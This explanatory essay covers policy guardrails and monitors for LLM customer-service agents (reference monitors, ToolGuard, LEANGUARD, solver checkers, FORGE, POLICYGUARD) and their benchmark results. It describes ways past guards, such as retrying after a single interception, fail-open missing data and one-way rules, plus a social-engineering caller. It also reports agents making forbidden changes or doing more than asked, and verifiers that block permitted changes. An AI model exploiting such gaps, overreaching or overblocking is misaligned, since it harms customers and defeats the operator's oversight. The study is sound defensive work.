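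Engineers had to contain unreliable software long before language models existed. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by many users, some of whom might be hostile. It described a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data or other resources against what that program is allowed to do. Anderson required the monitoring mechanism to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Nobody then has to prove that all the users' programs are correct.

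In the airline's case, the agent corresponds to the untrusted program. For the check to run on every access, the agent must have no other way to cancel a ticket, such as a second tool without the check. Unlike a verifier, a code guard that compares two times can be small enough to test thoroughly. Kang and colleagues describe POLICYGUIDE as inspired by the reference monitor, but don't claim it strictly enforces the policy. The version they tested intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the feedback and immediately tries again can get through.

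Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes monitors of this kind, which watch a program step by step and halt it before a step that would break the policy. Schneider proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. Every violation of such a rule occurs at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can undo it.

"Never issue a refund before verifying the customer's identity" is a rule of this type. The monitor keeps a record of earlier steps and blocks the refund if the verification is missing. But it can never detect a violation of "Every customer who is entitled to a refund eventually gets one", because the refund could still arrive however long the customer has waited. A deadline would fix that problem, but the monitor could only stop the agent when the deadline passed, not issue the missing refund.

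Some machines can't safely stop when a controller makes a mistake. An aircraft in the air, for example, still needs a flight controller. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) explains the *Simplex architecture*, which keeps a simple, well-understood controller as a backup for a complex one that performs better. Monitoring software switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state it couldn't recover from.

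A customer-service operator can also prepare a substitute, such as a fixed cancellation form or a *handoff*, which passes the conversation or the decision to a human employee. Refusing to act usually does less harm than it would in an aircraft, because the booking stays as it was, but a customer who is entitled to a change still needs a person or a system to make it.

GPT 5.4's airline results show how much this limitation matters. In 24 of the 50 tasks, the agent should refuse a forbidden change, and in the other 26 it should make a permitted one. The reported rates imply that 13 of the 72 failed runs came from the refusal tasks and 59 came from tasks in which the customer was entitled to a change. A guard that blocked every forbidden action would still leave most of these customers without the right result.

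Kang and colleagues also ran the agent with the code guards released by Zwerdling and colleagues. The share of refusal tasks completed all four times rose from 0.750 to 0.875. For tasks with permitted changes, that share stayed at 0.192 (five of 26), and the average success rate fell. Some newer guardrails send the agent *remediation*, which is feedback on what was missing and what to do next. The agent gets another chance but still has to produce the right action.

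### Changing the model or changing the check

Suppose the airline extends free cancellation from 24 hours to 48. If it had trained the old rule into its model, it would need new examples, another round of training and new tests. Kang and colleagues note that the models behind these agents are often so large, and so closed to outsiders, that training them on one company's rules is impossible or impractical. The supplier also decides when the model changes. The airline owns its code guard, so its programmer can replace 24 with 48 and test the new version the same day.

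The airline would also have to update the policy in the agent's prompt, or the agent would keep refusing customers in their second day.

Editing the prompt is as quick as editing the guard, but the result depends on the model. Yao and colleagues tested this by removing the policy from the prompt. GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while the weaker GPT-3.5's fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so GPT-3.5 had evidently gained little from having the rules. On the shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, GPT-4o lost only 4.4 points. Operators can't get much out of writing rules unless the model is good enough to use them, which is a strong reason to want better models.

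A code guard is also easier to test than an agent. One test at 47 hours and 59 minutes and another at 48 hours and one minute will show whether the new limit works. An agent may refuse a request today and grant the same request tomorrow. If it breaks a rule in 1% of conversations, there is about a 5% chance that 300 independent test conversations will contain no violation. The operator also has to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because the new version may fail on requests that the old one handled well. These tests are inexpensive. Barres and colleagues spent about $40 to run GPT-4.1 once through all 279 tasks in their three domains.

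A better model can improve parts of the conversation that a guardrail can't. In Sierra's banking tests, the strongest agents searched the documents again when a customer mentioned something new, while the weakest searched once at the start and relied on those results. A guardrail can block an action based on the wrong document, but it won't find the right one. Many models also did more than the customer had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. Better judgement prevents this mistake, but a check that requires the customer's permission before each change can also prevent it.

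Neither approach corrects a bad policy. If the airline's written rule still says 24 hours when management has decided on 48, the agent and the guard will both apply the written rule and turn away customers who should get their money back.

### Would a good enough model make the check redundant?

As a model improves, a guardrail has fewer mistakes to prevent, but it may still stop just as many permitted actions. If the violation rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a check that catches 90% of violations prevents 90 in 100,000 conversations instead of 900. At some point, the false blocks will do more damage than the remaining violations would.

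Some evidence already supports this objection. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a guardrail correctly refused in all four runs on 23 of the 24 refusal tasks, so there were almost no mistakes on those tasks for a guardrail to prevent. Adding the rigid code guards lowered the model's overall pass^4 from 0.72 to 0.58.

A verifier that read the conversation, however, raised Sonnet 4.6's pass^4 to 0.78. The harm therefore came from the kind of guardrail, and a stronger model could still benefit from a suitable one. The verifier added only six points for Sonnet 4.6, or three tasks on this test, compared with 12 each for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 for the small GPT 5.4-mini. After running four more trials with Sonnet 4.6, Kang and colleagues estimated with 95% confidence that the verifier raised its average success rate by between 0.5 and 7.5 points.

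Four models are too few to work out when the benefit would disappear, and all four are behind the current leaders. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in the September 2026 update of Artificial Analysis's general index. A verifier might not help either of them on the airline tasks, but it might help more on the banking tasks, where the best agents still fail about half the time.

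Operators are also likely to give a better agent more to do. If the violation rate falls to a tenth of what it was and the agent handles ten times as many conversations, the number of violations stays the same. Mistakes may also become more expensive if the company now trusts the agent with larger refunds or with disputes that employees used to handle.

The objection is weakest against simple limits that code can check exactly. A cap on what a car dealer's chatbot may offer does little harm if the chatbot never exceeds it, and can prevent a large loss if the chatbot exceeds it even once. If the cap is set correctly and the data is reliable, a better model gives the dealer little reason to remove it. There is more reason to remove a guard that checks for a fixed list of phrases to decide whether a customer has agreed. As agents get better at understanding customers, a growing share of the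 bookings this guard blocks will be ones the customer did confirm.

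## How do limits and rules in code stop a forbidden action?

An airline that never wants its agent to cancel a ticket can leave out the cancellation tool. The model may still write a cancellation call, but the airline's program has no function to run. Operators can set other limits that also work without judging the conversation, such as read-only access, a cap on the amount the agent may pay out, or a required login before any tool returns personal data.

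### Limits that need no judgement

Models sometimes request tools they don't have. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail of the same name with five models on τ²-bench's shop, airline and telecom tasks. The guardrail stopped 1,702 calls, 534 of which named a tool the agent had no permission to use. Nearly all of those 534 came from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's phone themselves. Invalid calls like these also changed no data in the runs without the guardrail, so leaving out the tool was enough protection.

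With read-only access, the agent can look up the 36-hour-old ticket and explain why the customer can't cancel it. The agent can't change any booking, so customers who are entitled to a change have to ask an employee or use a form on the website.

The operator has to decide which amount a spending cap limits. If the cap is $50 per refund, four refunds of $40 on the same order all pass the check, and the customer receives $160. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a cumulative sum violation, one of several ways a process can break a policy even though every step passes its own check. To prevent it, the program has to keep a running total for each order or customer and check that total against the limit.

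If the program adds a refund to that total only after the payment system confirms it, a second refund can pass the check while the first is still pending. LEANGUARD avoids this by recording each approved call before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, the amount stays reserved.

A login tells the program who the customer is, and nothing in the chat can change that. Whatever reservation number the model puts in a call, the program can check whether the booking belongs to that customer. In the tests by Sankar and colleagues, 268 of the stopped calls concerned a booking, account or other record that the customer did not own. A call could fail this check without anyone intending harm, for example if the model mixes up two reservation numbers.

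None of these limits can distinguish an 18-hour-old ticket from a 36-hour-old one. The program needs the booking record and the airline's rule to do that.

### A guard for the cancellation tool

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that a tool raises no error when it carries out a forbidden call, so the system has no signal that anything went wrong. A guard in front of the tool blocks the call and returns a visible refusal.

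A guard must be placed where every tool call passes through it. In τ²-bench, all the agent's tool calls go through one function, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes adding a guard by replacing only that function. The new version checks each call that would change data against the rules and the current database. If it refuses a call, the agent receives an ordinary tool error. The agent's model and prompt don't need to change.

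For the airline, the guard on cancellations could look like this:

```
before cancel_reservation(id) runs:
    b = look up reservation id in the booking system
    if b, b.booked_at, b.cabin, b.insurance or b.flight_status is missing:
        BLOCK "Booking data unavailable. Hand over to an employee."

    eligible = (now - b.booked_at <= 24 hours)
               or b.flight_status == "cancelled by airline"
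               or b.cabin == "business"
               or (b.insurance == "yes" and reason in ["health", "weather"])

    if not eligible:
        BLOCK "The policy forbids this cancellation. Explain why."
    if not confirmed:
        BLOCK "Ask the customer to confirm, then try again."
    ALLOW
```

The guard looks up the reservation itself because the agent may have read a different one. The customer booked her ticket 36 hours ago, at 03:00 on 14 May. The airline has not cancelled the flight, the ticket is economy, and the insurance field is "no". All four conditions fail, so the tool doesn't run. If she had booked 18 hours ago, the first condition would hold and the guard would only need to check her confirmation.

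Ordinary code is bad at extracting the values *reason* and *confirmed* from the conversation. A second model can extract them, but it makes errors too.

Whoever writes even these few lines has to decide cases that the written policy leaves open, and should probably ask whoever wrote the policy about them. For example, the "<=" allows a cancellation at exactly 24 hours. A single flight status is also too simple for a trip with two flights if the airline has cancelled only one.

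### ToolGuard: writing the guards in advance

Someone could write such guards by hand for the fictional airline's six tools that change data, but a large company may have hundreds of tools and policies that change every month. Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM therefore built ToolGuard, which uses a language model to write the guard code before the agent goes into service.

In the first step, the model collects the policy rules that apply to each tool and copies the passages they come from. It then searches for rules it missed, splits complicated ones into smaller units, and merges duplicates. If a rule can't be checked from the tool call, the chat history and earlier tool results, the model sets it aside with an explanation for a human reviewer. For each remaining rule, it writes examples of requests that follow the rule and requests that break it. One permitted example is cancelling an economy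 ticket booked 18 hours ago.

An expert can correct the result in an interface that shows which parts of the policy have no link to the selected tool.

In the second step, ordinary software uses the tool descriptions to generate an empty code skeleton, which is more than 800 lines long for the airline. The model turns each example into a test before it writes any guard. In one test, three passengers want economy seats, but a made-up reply from the flight-search tool lists only two available. The model then writes a separate guard function for each rule and revises it until it passes the tests or reaches the attempt limit.

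The finished guard runs just before its tool. It receives the call's arguments and the chat history, and it can use read-only tools to look up current data. The call goes ahead only if it passes every function's check for that tool. Otherwise, the agent gets an explanation of the broken rule and has to revise its plan.

The code and the tests are both based on the same model's interpretation of the policy. If that interpretation gets a rule wrong, the guard can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore evaluated both steps against work done by people. The figures below are from the July 2025 version of their paper, which they revised that October.

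For the first step, one author linked the policy to the tools by hand to create a reference, and two others reviewed it. GPT-4o came closest to this reference, with an F1 of 0.80. *F1* combines precision and recall. GPT-4o's precision, the share of its passages that were correct, was 0.88, and its recall, the share of the correct passages that it found, was 0.77. The lower recall is the bigger problem, because a reviewer can delete a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one.

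Longer documents made the mapping worse. F1 dropped to 0.65 when Zwerdling and colleagues added unrelated retail rules after the airline's policy, and to 0.71 when they put those rules before it. The airline's policy is only about 1,200 words long, so a real company's manual could well be harder to map.

The second step was tested with 61 handwritten tests, 25 with permitted actions and 36 with violations. GPT-4.1 wrote the best guards. Its guards passed an average of 82% of the tests for each tool when it started from the human-made mapping, and 75% when it started from the best automatic mapping. Results varied widely between tools, from 54% for the worst guard to 100% for the best.

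The guards failed more often on permitted actions than on violations. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to invented pieces of code that crash a guard before it finishes. A crashed guard can't approve a call, so these bugs block permitted actions.

Even these imperfect guards helped when customers asked for something forbidden. On 22 such airline tasks, the fully automatic version raised the average success rate from 0.450 to 0.685. The number of tasks completed in all ten attempts rose from five to 11. Showing the agent the policy again before each action added only one task. The experiment left out the other 28 airline tasks, so it couldn't measure the harm from blocking allowed actions.

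### LEANGUARD: permits, requirements and forbids

ToolGuard relies on tests to find errors in its code. LEANGUARD adds mathematical proof. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks step by step.

A LEANGUARD policy has three kinds of rules. A *permit* allows the agent to use a certain kind of action. A *requirement* adds a condition, such as the customer's confirmation, that must hold whenever the requirement applies. A *forbid* blocks an action even if it is permitted and meets every requirement. For τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues wrote one permit per company for its agent's tools and expressed every prohibition as a requirement, so they needed no forbids.

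Rules can also refer to past events. *Once* means that an event happened earlier, for example that the agent looked up the reservation before changing it. *Previous* refers only to the last relevant event. *Since* means that a condition has held continuously from some event onwards, so a rule could require that the customer has stayed logged in since confirming. Each condition can have a time limit and can be restricted to one customer, conversation or booking. If a condition isn't restricted to one booking, looking up one reservation could satisfy the rule for another.

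Missing data can make a rule that contains the word "not" approve a forbidden action. Suppose the agent may cancel a flight only if it has not departed. If the departure status is missing and the program treats "departed" as false, then "not departed" becomes true, and the guard approves the cancellation of a flight that may already be in the air. LEANGUARD treats missing or malformed data as an error and refuses the call. A drawback of this fail-closed evaluation is that technical faults can also block calls. In the tests, a fault in the handling of prices blocked 72 calls.

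The full decision combines these parts. LEANGUARD allows a call in context c exactly when

(p₁(c) ∨ … ∨ pᵢ(c)) ∧ r₁(c) ∧ … ∧ rⱼ(c) ∧ ¬f₁(c) ∧ … ∧ ¬fₖ(c) ∧ ErrorFree(c),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The context c contains the proposed call with its arguments, the relevant facts from the operator's database, and the record of earlier events.

The p terms are the permits that apply, and at least one must be true. A tool with no permit is therefore blocked by default. The r terms are the requirements, which must all be true, and the f terms are the forbids, which must all be false. ErrorFree(c) is true only if the software evaluated every relevant rule without an error. For the 36-hour-old ticket, the permit for the airline's tools is true, but the eligibility requirement is false, so the action is blocked no matter how many other permits are added.

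Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every policy and every context, if LEANGUARD returns "allow", then the context satisfies this formula under a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. The definition has to be separate because the program that evaluates the rules could have bugs, such as confusing the previous event with any earlier event. Tests would catch such a bug only in the histories someone thought to try, whereas the proof covers all histories. Lean checks the proof when the operator builds the policy, so the proof adds no delay to individual calls.

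The theorem covers only the guard's verdict. Two other conditions must hold before we can conclude that the agent can't make a forbidden change. First, the facts given to the guard must match the real state of the booking system. If the guard reads yesterday's copy of the database, it can correctly apply the rule to an outdated record. Second, every consequential tool call must pass through the guard, as in Anderson's reference monitor.

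### LEANGUARD's results on τ²-bench

Sankar and colleagues translated the policies of the three τ²-bench companies into 45 rules, which cover 43 tools and take up 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, then attempted each of the 278 tasks once under each of three conditions: no guard, a guard that reported only that it had not executed the call, and a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

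| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed data | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions carried out later, after the agent met the missing condition | – | 34 | 48 |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 unguarded runs, or 2%. The true number may be higher because customer confirmations couldn't be checked afterwards. The counts were zero with LEANGUARD because it executes only calls that its own rules allow. These results confirm that the software worked, but not that its rules matched the policy.

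The same measure favours LEANGUARD in a comparison with two other guardrails, ToolSafe and Progent. At least one executed call broke the Lean rules in 1.6% of runs with ToolSafe and 2.6% of runs with Progent. Chance could explain the difference between either figure and the 2% rate without a guardrail.

Task success fell by 3.8 points with bare denials, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), and by 1.8 points with feedback, which could be chance (p = 0.21). The difference between these two results could also be chance, so the case for feedback rests mainly on how the agents behaved after a denial. With feedback, they repeated blocked calls less often, and the share of blocked actions they later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

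Almost all the lost tasks came from the shop. With feedback, success there fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while it rose slightly for the airline and the telecom company. One rule for the shop, which limits how often an agent can modify an order, is stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls. Part of the loss may therefore come from translating the policy too strictly rather than from guarding itself.

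Of the policy's 1,613 denials, only 153 occurred because the customer couldn't have what the agent was trying to provide. In 534 cases, the agent should have used one of its own tools. It had skipped an earlier step in 298 cases and lacked the customer's approval in 185. Another 191 denials concerned actions that had already been done.

The remaining 252 denials came from wrong values in the call, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. For these, Sankar and colleagues tried *proof-guided repair*, in which software searches a short list of small changes to the call for one that preserves what the customer wants and that it can prove the policy allows. For example, if an account has used 60 units of a budget of 100, the software could reduce a request for 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

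The search found a repair for 88 of the 252 denials, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 cases, it redirected a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only after the conversations had ended, so how much it would help an agent during one is unknown. It may help, since tasks succeeded more often when the agent later made the same correction itself (16 of 22) than when it didn't (7 of 66).

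### The price of read-only access

Tests of the same guardrail also show how large the downside of read-only access can be. Sankar and colleagues ran them in seven areas, including telecom, travel, finance and medicine, using DTap, a benchmark that mixes ordinary requests with attempts to manipulate the agent. The agent could read the customer's own records and public data but had no permission to change anything.

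With the guard, success on ordinary requests fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Among 1,918 ordinary cases that agents solved without the guard but failed with it, 992 were medical cases in which the guard blocked patient registration, making the rest of the task impossible. Another 810 required some other change, such as a booking, a stock trade, a case note or an email. Missing data and actions with unclear effects accounted for 103 cases, and the guard never intervened in the remaining 13.

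Success stayed at about 75% in telecom, where ordinary requests rarely need a change, but fell from 66.6% to zero in travel. An operator can therefore estimate the drop in success before switching to read-only access by counting how many past requests ended in a change to a booking or an account.

The choice is somewhat less stark than the test suggests, because the operator could also allow selected changes. A LEANGUARD permission can be limited to one customer, one resource and one operation, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. A travel company could permit new bookings under a certain price and leave cancellations to its staff. Under the read-only policy, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, partly because the agent could do so little. The protection would probably be weaker if the agent had more permissions.

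### Solvers and event records

LEANGUARD evaluates its rules directly. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) instead uses a *solver*, Z3, to check calls before they reach the airline's tools. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy every condition in a logical set. The policy becomes a list of conditions, and experts specify which values each tool's check needs, such as the booking time and cabin. When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o extracts those values from the conversation and the call's arguments. Z3 then determines whether all the conditions can be true together with the call.

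If any conditions conflict, the program blocks the call and tells the agent which ones. The agent gets up to three attempts to revise its plan.

The solver applies the rules exactly, but a language model supplies the facts. If GPT-4o extracts the wrong booking time, the verdict can be wrong even though the solver's logic is correct. A solver also handles missing facts differently from LEANGUARD. It allows a call if *some* values for the unknown facts would satisfy the rules. If the insurance status were left open, the solver could allow a call that is only permitted for customers with insurance. The list of required values exists partly to prevent this.

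In four runs of each airline task with GPT-4.1 as the agent, about half of the agent's changes were invalid without the checker, compared with 29% with it. The agent also made fewer correct changes with the checker. Overall success hardly changed but became more consistent. When the agent had to succeed four times in a row instead of once, its success rate fell by 26% with the checker and by 40% without it.

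Another approach decides whether to allow a call by checking a record of everything that led to it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, FORGE, which was called PCAS in an earlier version. FORGE stores messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph that links each event to those that may have influenced it. A rule can then follow a chain of influence, for instance from a document to a message to a refund. When several agents work at once, a chronological list of events can't show which of them influenced the call.

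The rules are written in Datalog, a language of if-then statements over a collection of facts. One airline rule denies a cancellation if the customer's reason counts as her own error, the agent has retrieved the reservation, and nothing establishes that cancellation is allowed. Any denial overrides all approvals. If no rule approves or denies the action, the operator's default setting applies.

Datalog treats every fact it can't derive as false. This is cautious in the last part of the cancellation rule, because missing evidence of eligibility leads to a denial. It isn't cautious in the second part, because the rule doesn't apply if the agent never retrieved the reservation, and another rule or the default then has to stop the call. LEANGUARD avoids this problem by treating missing data as an error.

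Like LEANGUARD's guarantee, FORGE's depends on accurate facts and complete coverage of the agent's actions. For the airline, some facts come from the customer's messages. Kang and colleagues criticise the published PCAS rules for searching these messages for keywords, which fails when the customer uses different words.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that PCAS raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93%. For τ²-bench, the current version of the PCAS paper reports task success rather than compliance. Palumbo and colleagues ran three models four times on each task, and average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks.

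GPT-5.2 benefited most, completing 62% of airline tasks in all four attempts, up from 34%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best of the three without a guard, fell from 76% to 68%, a difference of four tasks. With so few tasks, the drop may be chance, but it fits the earlier evidence that better agents gain less from a guardrail.

The entire airline gain came from cases in which FORGE intervened. It denied at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model, and the average success rate in those 33 was 31.1 points higher than without the guard. Averaged across all 150, the gain was 6.8 points. The check usually took less than a millisecond, and total running time increased by less than 7%.

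These results don't show which design is best. Winston and colleagues tested one older model, Palumbo and colleagues tested three leading ones, and Sankar and colleagues used much smaller models. Each team also wrote its own version of the airline's rules, so a difference in scores may come from the rules rather than the software that enforces them.

### When the formal rule misstates the policy

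All these systems enforce a formal version of the policy, which someone has to translate from ordinary prose. Winston and colleagues needed four attempts to do this. When they asked a model to write the conditions directly, it produced undefined symbols and incomplete rules. When they let the model correct its errors, the code was valid, but it was only 50 to 60 lines long and lacked many essential rules.

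For the third attempt, they used a commercial tool from Amazon Web Services built for this kind of translation. It produced around 600 lines, and a language model acting as judge estimated that these covered about 95% of the policy. Yet the solver still approved forbidden cancellations. The translation contained a one-way rule:

booked within 24 hours → cancellation allowed.

This says what happens inside the 24 hours and nothing about what happens afterwards. For the 36-hour-old ticket, the left side is false, so the rule is satisfied whether or not the airline allows the cancellation. The solver is free to choose "allowed". The policy actually means

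cancellation allowed ↔ (within 24 hours ∨ cancelled by airline ∨ business class ∨ (insured ∧ covered reason)),

where the double arrow means that each side is true exactly when the other is. People understand "you can cancel within 24 hours" as ruling out later cancellations, unless another exception applies. A solver needs that stated.

Winston and colleagues closed such gaps by rewriting their instructions to the model and correcting its output by hand. They also used the benchmark to find rules that were too loose, which helped them refine the rules before testing them on the same benchmark. The checker might therefore do worse on requests they didn't use for tuning.

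Other translations leave out rules altogether. In the LEANGUARD experiment, a second model read the finished conversations and flagged possible violations in 6.5% of the runs with feedback, even though the guard had approved every executed call in those runs. Some of these flags were mistakes by the second model, which couldn't see all the data. Others pointed to requirements that the Lean rules didn't cover, such as a cumulative cap on the extra data a telecom customer can buy, which a check on single purchases misses.

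*interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes a precise specification of each policy rule, then writes the checking code and a Lean proof that the code matches the specification. The proof rules out errors in turning the specification into code, but the specification is still a model's interpretation of the policy and may be wrong. If the policy allows refunds only to the card the customer paid with, but the specification allows any card she owns, the proof will still succeed and the code will allow refunds to the wrong card.

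Palumbo and colleagues check their translations by looking for policy requirements without a formal rule and formal rules without support in the policy. Software can also search the rules for contradictions. When these checks fail, the original policy may be at fault. For example, the airline's list of actions that need confirmation omits cancellation, so a programmer who follows it will write a guard that lets the agent cancel without asking.

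Tests written by people who know the policy can expose some of these errors. One test with the 36-hour-old ticket would reveal the one-way rule, because the checker would approve a cancellation that the airline forbids. But if everyone who worked on the rules overlooked the same sentence in the policy, neither the rules nor the tests will cover it.

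## How can a second model check what was said in the conversation?

A customer who is ill and has travel insurance writes to the airline's agent, and the agent proposes to cancel her reservation. In one version of the conversation, she has just written "yes, please cancel it", and in another, she has only asked how long a refund would take. The proposed cancellation call and the booking record are identical in both versions. A check based only on these gives the same result both times, so it either allows a cancellation she never agreed to or blocks one she asked for.

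### What a check loses without the history

Kang and colleagues turn this limit into a theorem in their paper on POLICYGUARD, a guardrail that gives a verifier the whole conversation. Let A be the proposed call, H the messages and tool results before it, and Y the correct verdict, which is 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Let p(H, A) be the probability that the call complies, given both the history and the call. A check that sees only the call gives it a score g(A) between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the squared difference between g(A) and Y, known as the *Brier loss*. The lowest average penalty that such a check can reach is

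E[p(H, A)(1 − p(H, A))] + E[Var(p(H, A) | A)],

where E is the average over all cases and Var is the variance among histories that lead to the same call. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for a check that saw everything, for instance because the customer's answer was ambiguous. The second term is the excess risk from ignoring the history.

The excess arises because the check must give each call a single score, whatever conversation preceded it. The best score is the average of p over the histories that could have produced the call, and the variance measures how far p spreads around that average. If half of all cancellation calls follow a clear yes (p = 1) and the other half don't (p = 0), the best score is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25 every time. A check with the full history could reduce the penalty to zero. If nine calls in ten follow a yes, the best score is 0.9 and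 the average penalty falls to 0.09. Ignoring the conversation therefore adds little to the penalty when the agent nearly always asks first.

Kang and colleagues describe the theorem as a standard result and don't claim that a model with the full history will judge it correctly. The theorem doesn't require the check to be a language model. If the airline put a "Confirm cancellation" button in the chat window, the program could record the click, and ordinary code could look for it. Sankar and colleagues feed LEANGUARD a record of earlier events for the same reason. A language model is useful when the missing information exists only in the customer's words.

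To see how often that happens, Kang and colleagues split the airline's policy into 43 requirements. Of these, 14 depend only on the arguments of the call, such as the limit of five passengers per reservation. The other 29, or 67%, depend on the conversation or on data from an earlier lookup. But according to the paper's labels, ten of those 29 need only the lookup, which a code guard can do itself. Checking the remaining 19, or 44% of the total, requires access to what the customer and the agent wrote.

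*Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) describes a caller who tells an AI customer-service agent that a supervisor has already verified her identity, then asks for the social security number on file. Her request looks harmless by itself, and only the rest of the call shows that no one verified her identity. Luque Pérez works for Parloa, which sells customer-service agents and a guard model that reads the whole conversation to catch such cases.

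### How POLICYGUARD judges a call

Kang and colleagues published POLICYGUARD in June 2026. Before the agent goes into service, a language model uses the policy to write checklists for the agent's mutating tools, which change data, as opposed to its read-only ones. Each checklist contains fixed limits and required steps, with the evidence that would show each step has happened. The checklist for booking a flight, for example, includes offering travel insurance, and the evidence is that the agent asked and the customer answered yes or no. A reviewing model compares the checklists with the policy and corrects them.

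During a conversation, read-only calls run without a check. When the agent proposes one of the airline's six calls that change data, the program holds it back and sends the verifier a single request containing the proposed call, the full policy, the checklist for that tool and the conversation so far, including tool results. The program shortens any message of more than 1,500 characters. The verifier's instructions, also in the request, are to accept the customer's word about what she wants, but to trust facts such as when she booked only if a tool result confirms them.

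The verifier marks each item on the checklist as met or not met, then gives a verdict of "pass" or "block". An unmet item doesn't automatically block the call, because the policy might not require that step in this case. The tool runs if the verdict is "pass". If it is "block", the program removes the proposed call from the record and sends the agent one to three sentences on how to fix the problem.

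In the version where the customer only asked about refunds, the cancellation doesn't meet the confirmation requirement. The remediation might be for the agent to summarise the cancellation and ask her to confirm it. If she does, the agent can propose the same call again, and the conversation history will now include her confirmation.

A model wrote the checklist and a model reviewed it, so Kang and colleagues also compared it with the policy by hand. The checklist covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and eight partially, and omitted one, the rule that customers can't change cabin once they have taken any of the flights. Two of its 48 items had no basis in the policy, and it gave gold members in business class three free bags instead of four. The verifier also receives the original policy, so it could notice such errors, but it isn't guaranteed to.

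### Results on the airline tasks

Kang and colleagues ran three agents four times on each of the 50 airline tasks. The verifier used the same model as the agent, so that a stronger model couldn't correct a weaker one's mistakes. The table shows pass^4, the share of tasks completed in all four runs. The brackets give the number of these tasks, first among the 24 that call for a refusal and then among the 26 that call for a permitted change.

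| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | Verifier with policy only | POLICYGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 (18 + 5) | 0.52 (21 + 5) | 0.48 (22 + 2) | 0.58 (24 + 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 (23 + 13) | 0.58 (24 + 5) | 0.74 (23 + 14) | 0.78 (24 + 15) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 (18 + 6) | 0.44 (19 + 3) | 0.50 (18 + 7) | 0.60 (24 + 6) |

With POLICYGUARD, all three agents handled every refusal task correctly in all four runs. On permitted changes, it improved Sonnet 4.6's result by two tasks but didn't improve GPT 5.4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. POLICYGUARD therefore stopped forbidden actions without getting in the way of permitted ones, as a guardrail should.

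With the verifier, Gemini became more consistent without succeeding more often. Gemini succeeded in 139 of its 200 runs with the verifier and 140 without it, but the number of tasks it completed all four times rose from 24 to 30.

With only fifty tasks, the uncertainty for each model is large. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in pass^4 runs from 2 to 24 points for GPT 5.4 and from 0 to 26 for Gemini. For Sonnet, the interval excluded zero only after Kang and colleagues ran four extra trials and measured average success instead of pass^4. Several other comparisons have intervals that include zero, such as POLICYGUARD's advantage over ToolGuard with GPT 5.4 (−4 to +16 points).

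The evidence is firmer when the three agents' results are combined. In 20 cases, an agent completed a task all four times with POLICYGUARD but not without a guard, and in five cases the reverse was true (p = 0.003). On tasks that called for a refusal, the split was 13 to 0 in favor of POLICYGUARD. On tasks that called for a permitted change, it was 7 to 5, a difference that could easily be chance.

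The results barely carried over to the other two businesses. With GPT 5.4, pass^4 rose from 0.596 to 0.605 in the shop and from 0.193 to 0.202 at the telecom company, a gain of one task out of 114 in each. This is better evidence that the method did no harm there than that it transfers, although Kang and colleagues present it as evidence of transfer. Many telecom mistakes happen while the agent is guiding the customer through a repair, before it makes any tool call that would trigger the verifier.

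### What the verifier needs to see

To test whether the conversation mattered, Kang and colleagues removed the customer's and agent's messages from the verifier's input, leaving only the tool calls and results. They used GPT 5.4 and the version without a checklist. Without the messages, no permitted change got through in 104 runs, compared with a 26% success rate on the same runs when the verifier had them.

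The verifier without the messages succeeded in 99% of runs on refusals instead of 96%, so a test made up only of forbidden requests would have ranked it first. It could hardly fail on those requests, because it was blocking every change.

The 26% is a poor result, because GPT 5.4 without any guard succeeded in 43% of the same runs. The verifier that had the policy and the conversation but no checklist was stopping many changes it should have allowed. A verifier with the checklist and the conversation but no policy did about as badly, at 29%. A verifier with both the policy and the checklist brought the rate back to 44%. The policy seems to help by showing when a checklist item doesn't apply. However, the verifier without the policy also followed a stricter rule that blocked the call if any item was unmet, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the rule.

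This makes the design look fragile. With GPT 5.4, the verifier prevented many legitimate changes without a generated checklist and none with one. With Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the version without a checklist didn't cause this problem, so an operator can't assume that instructions tuned on one model will suit another.

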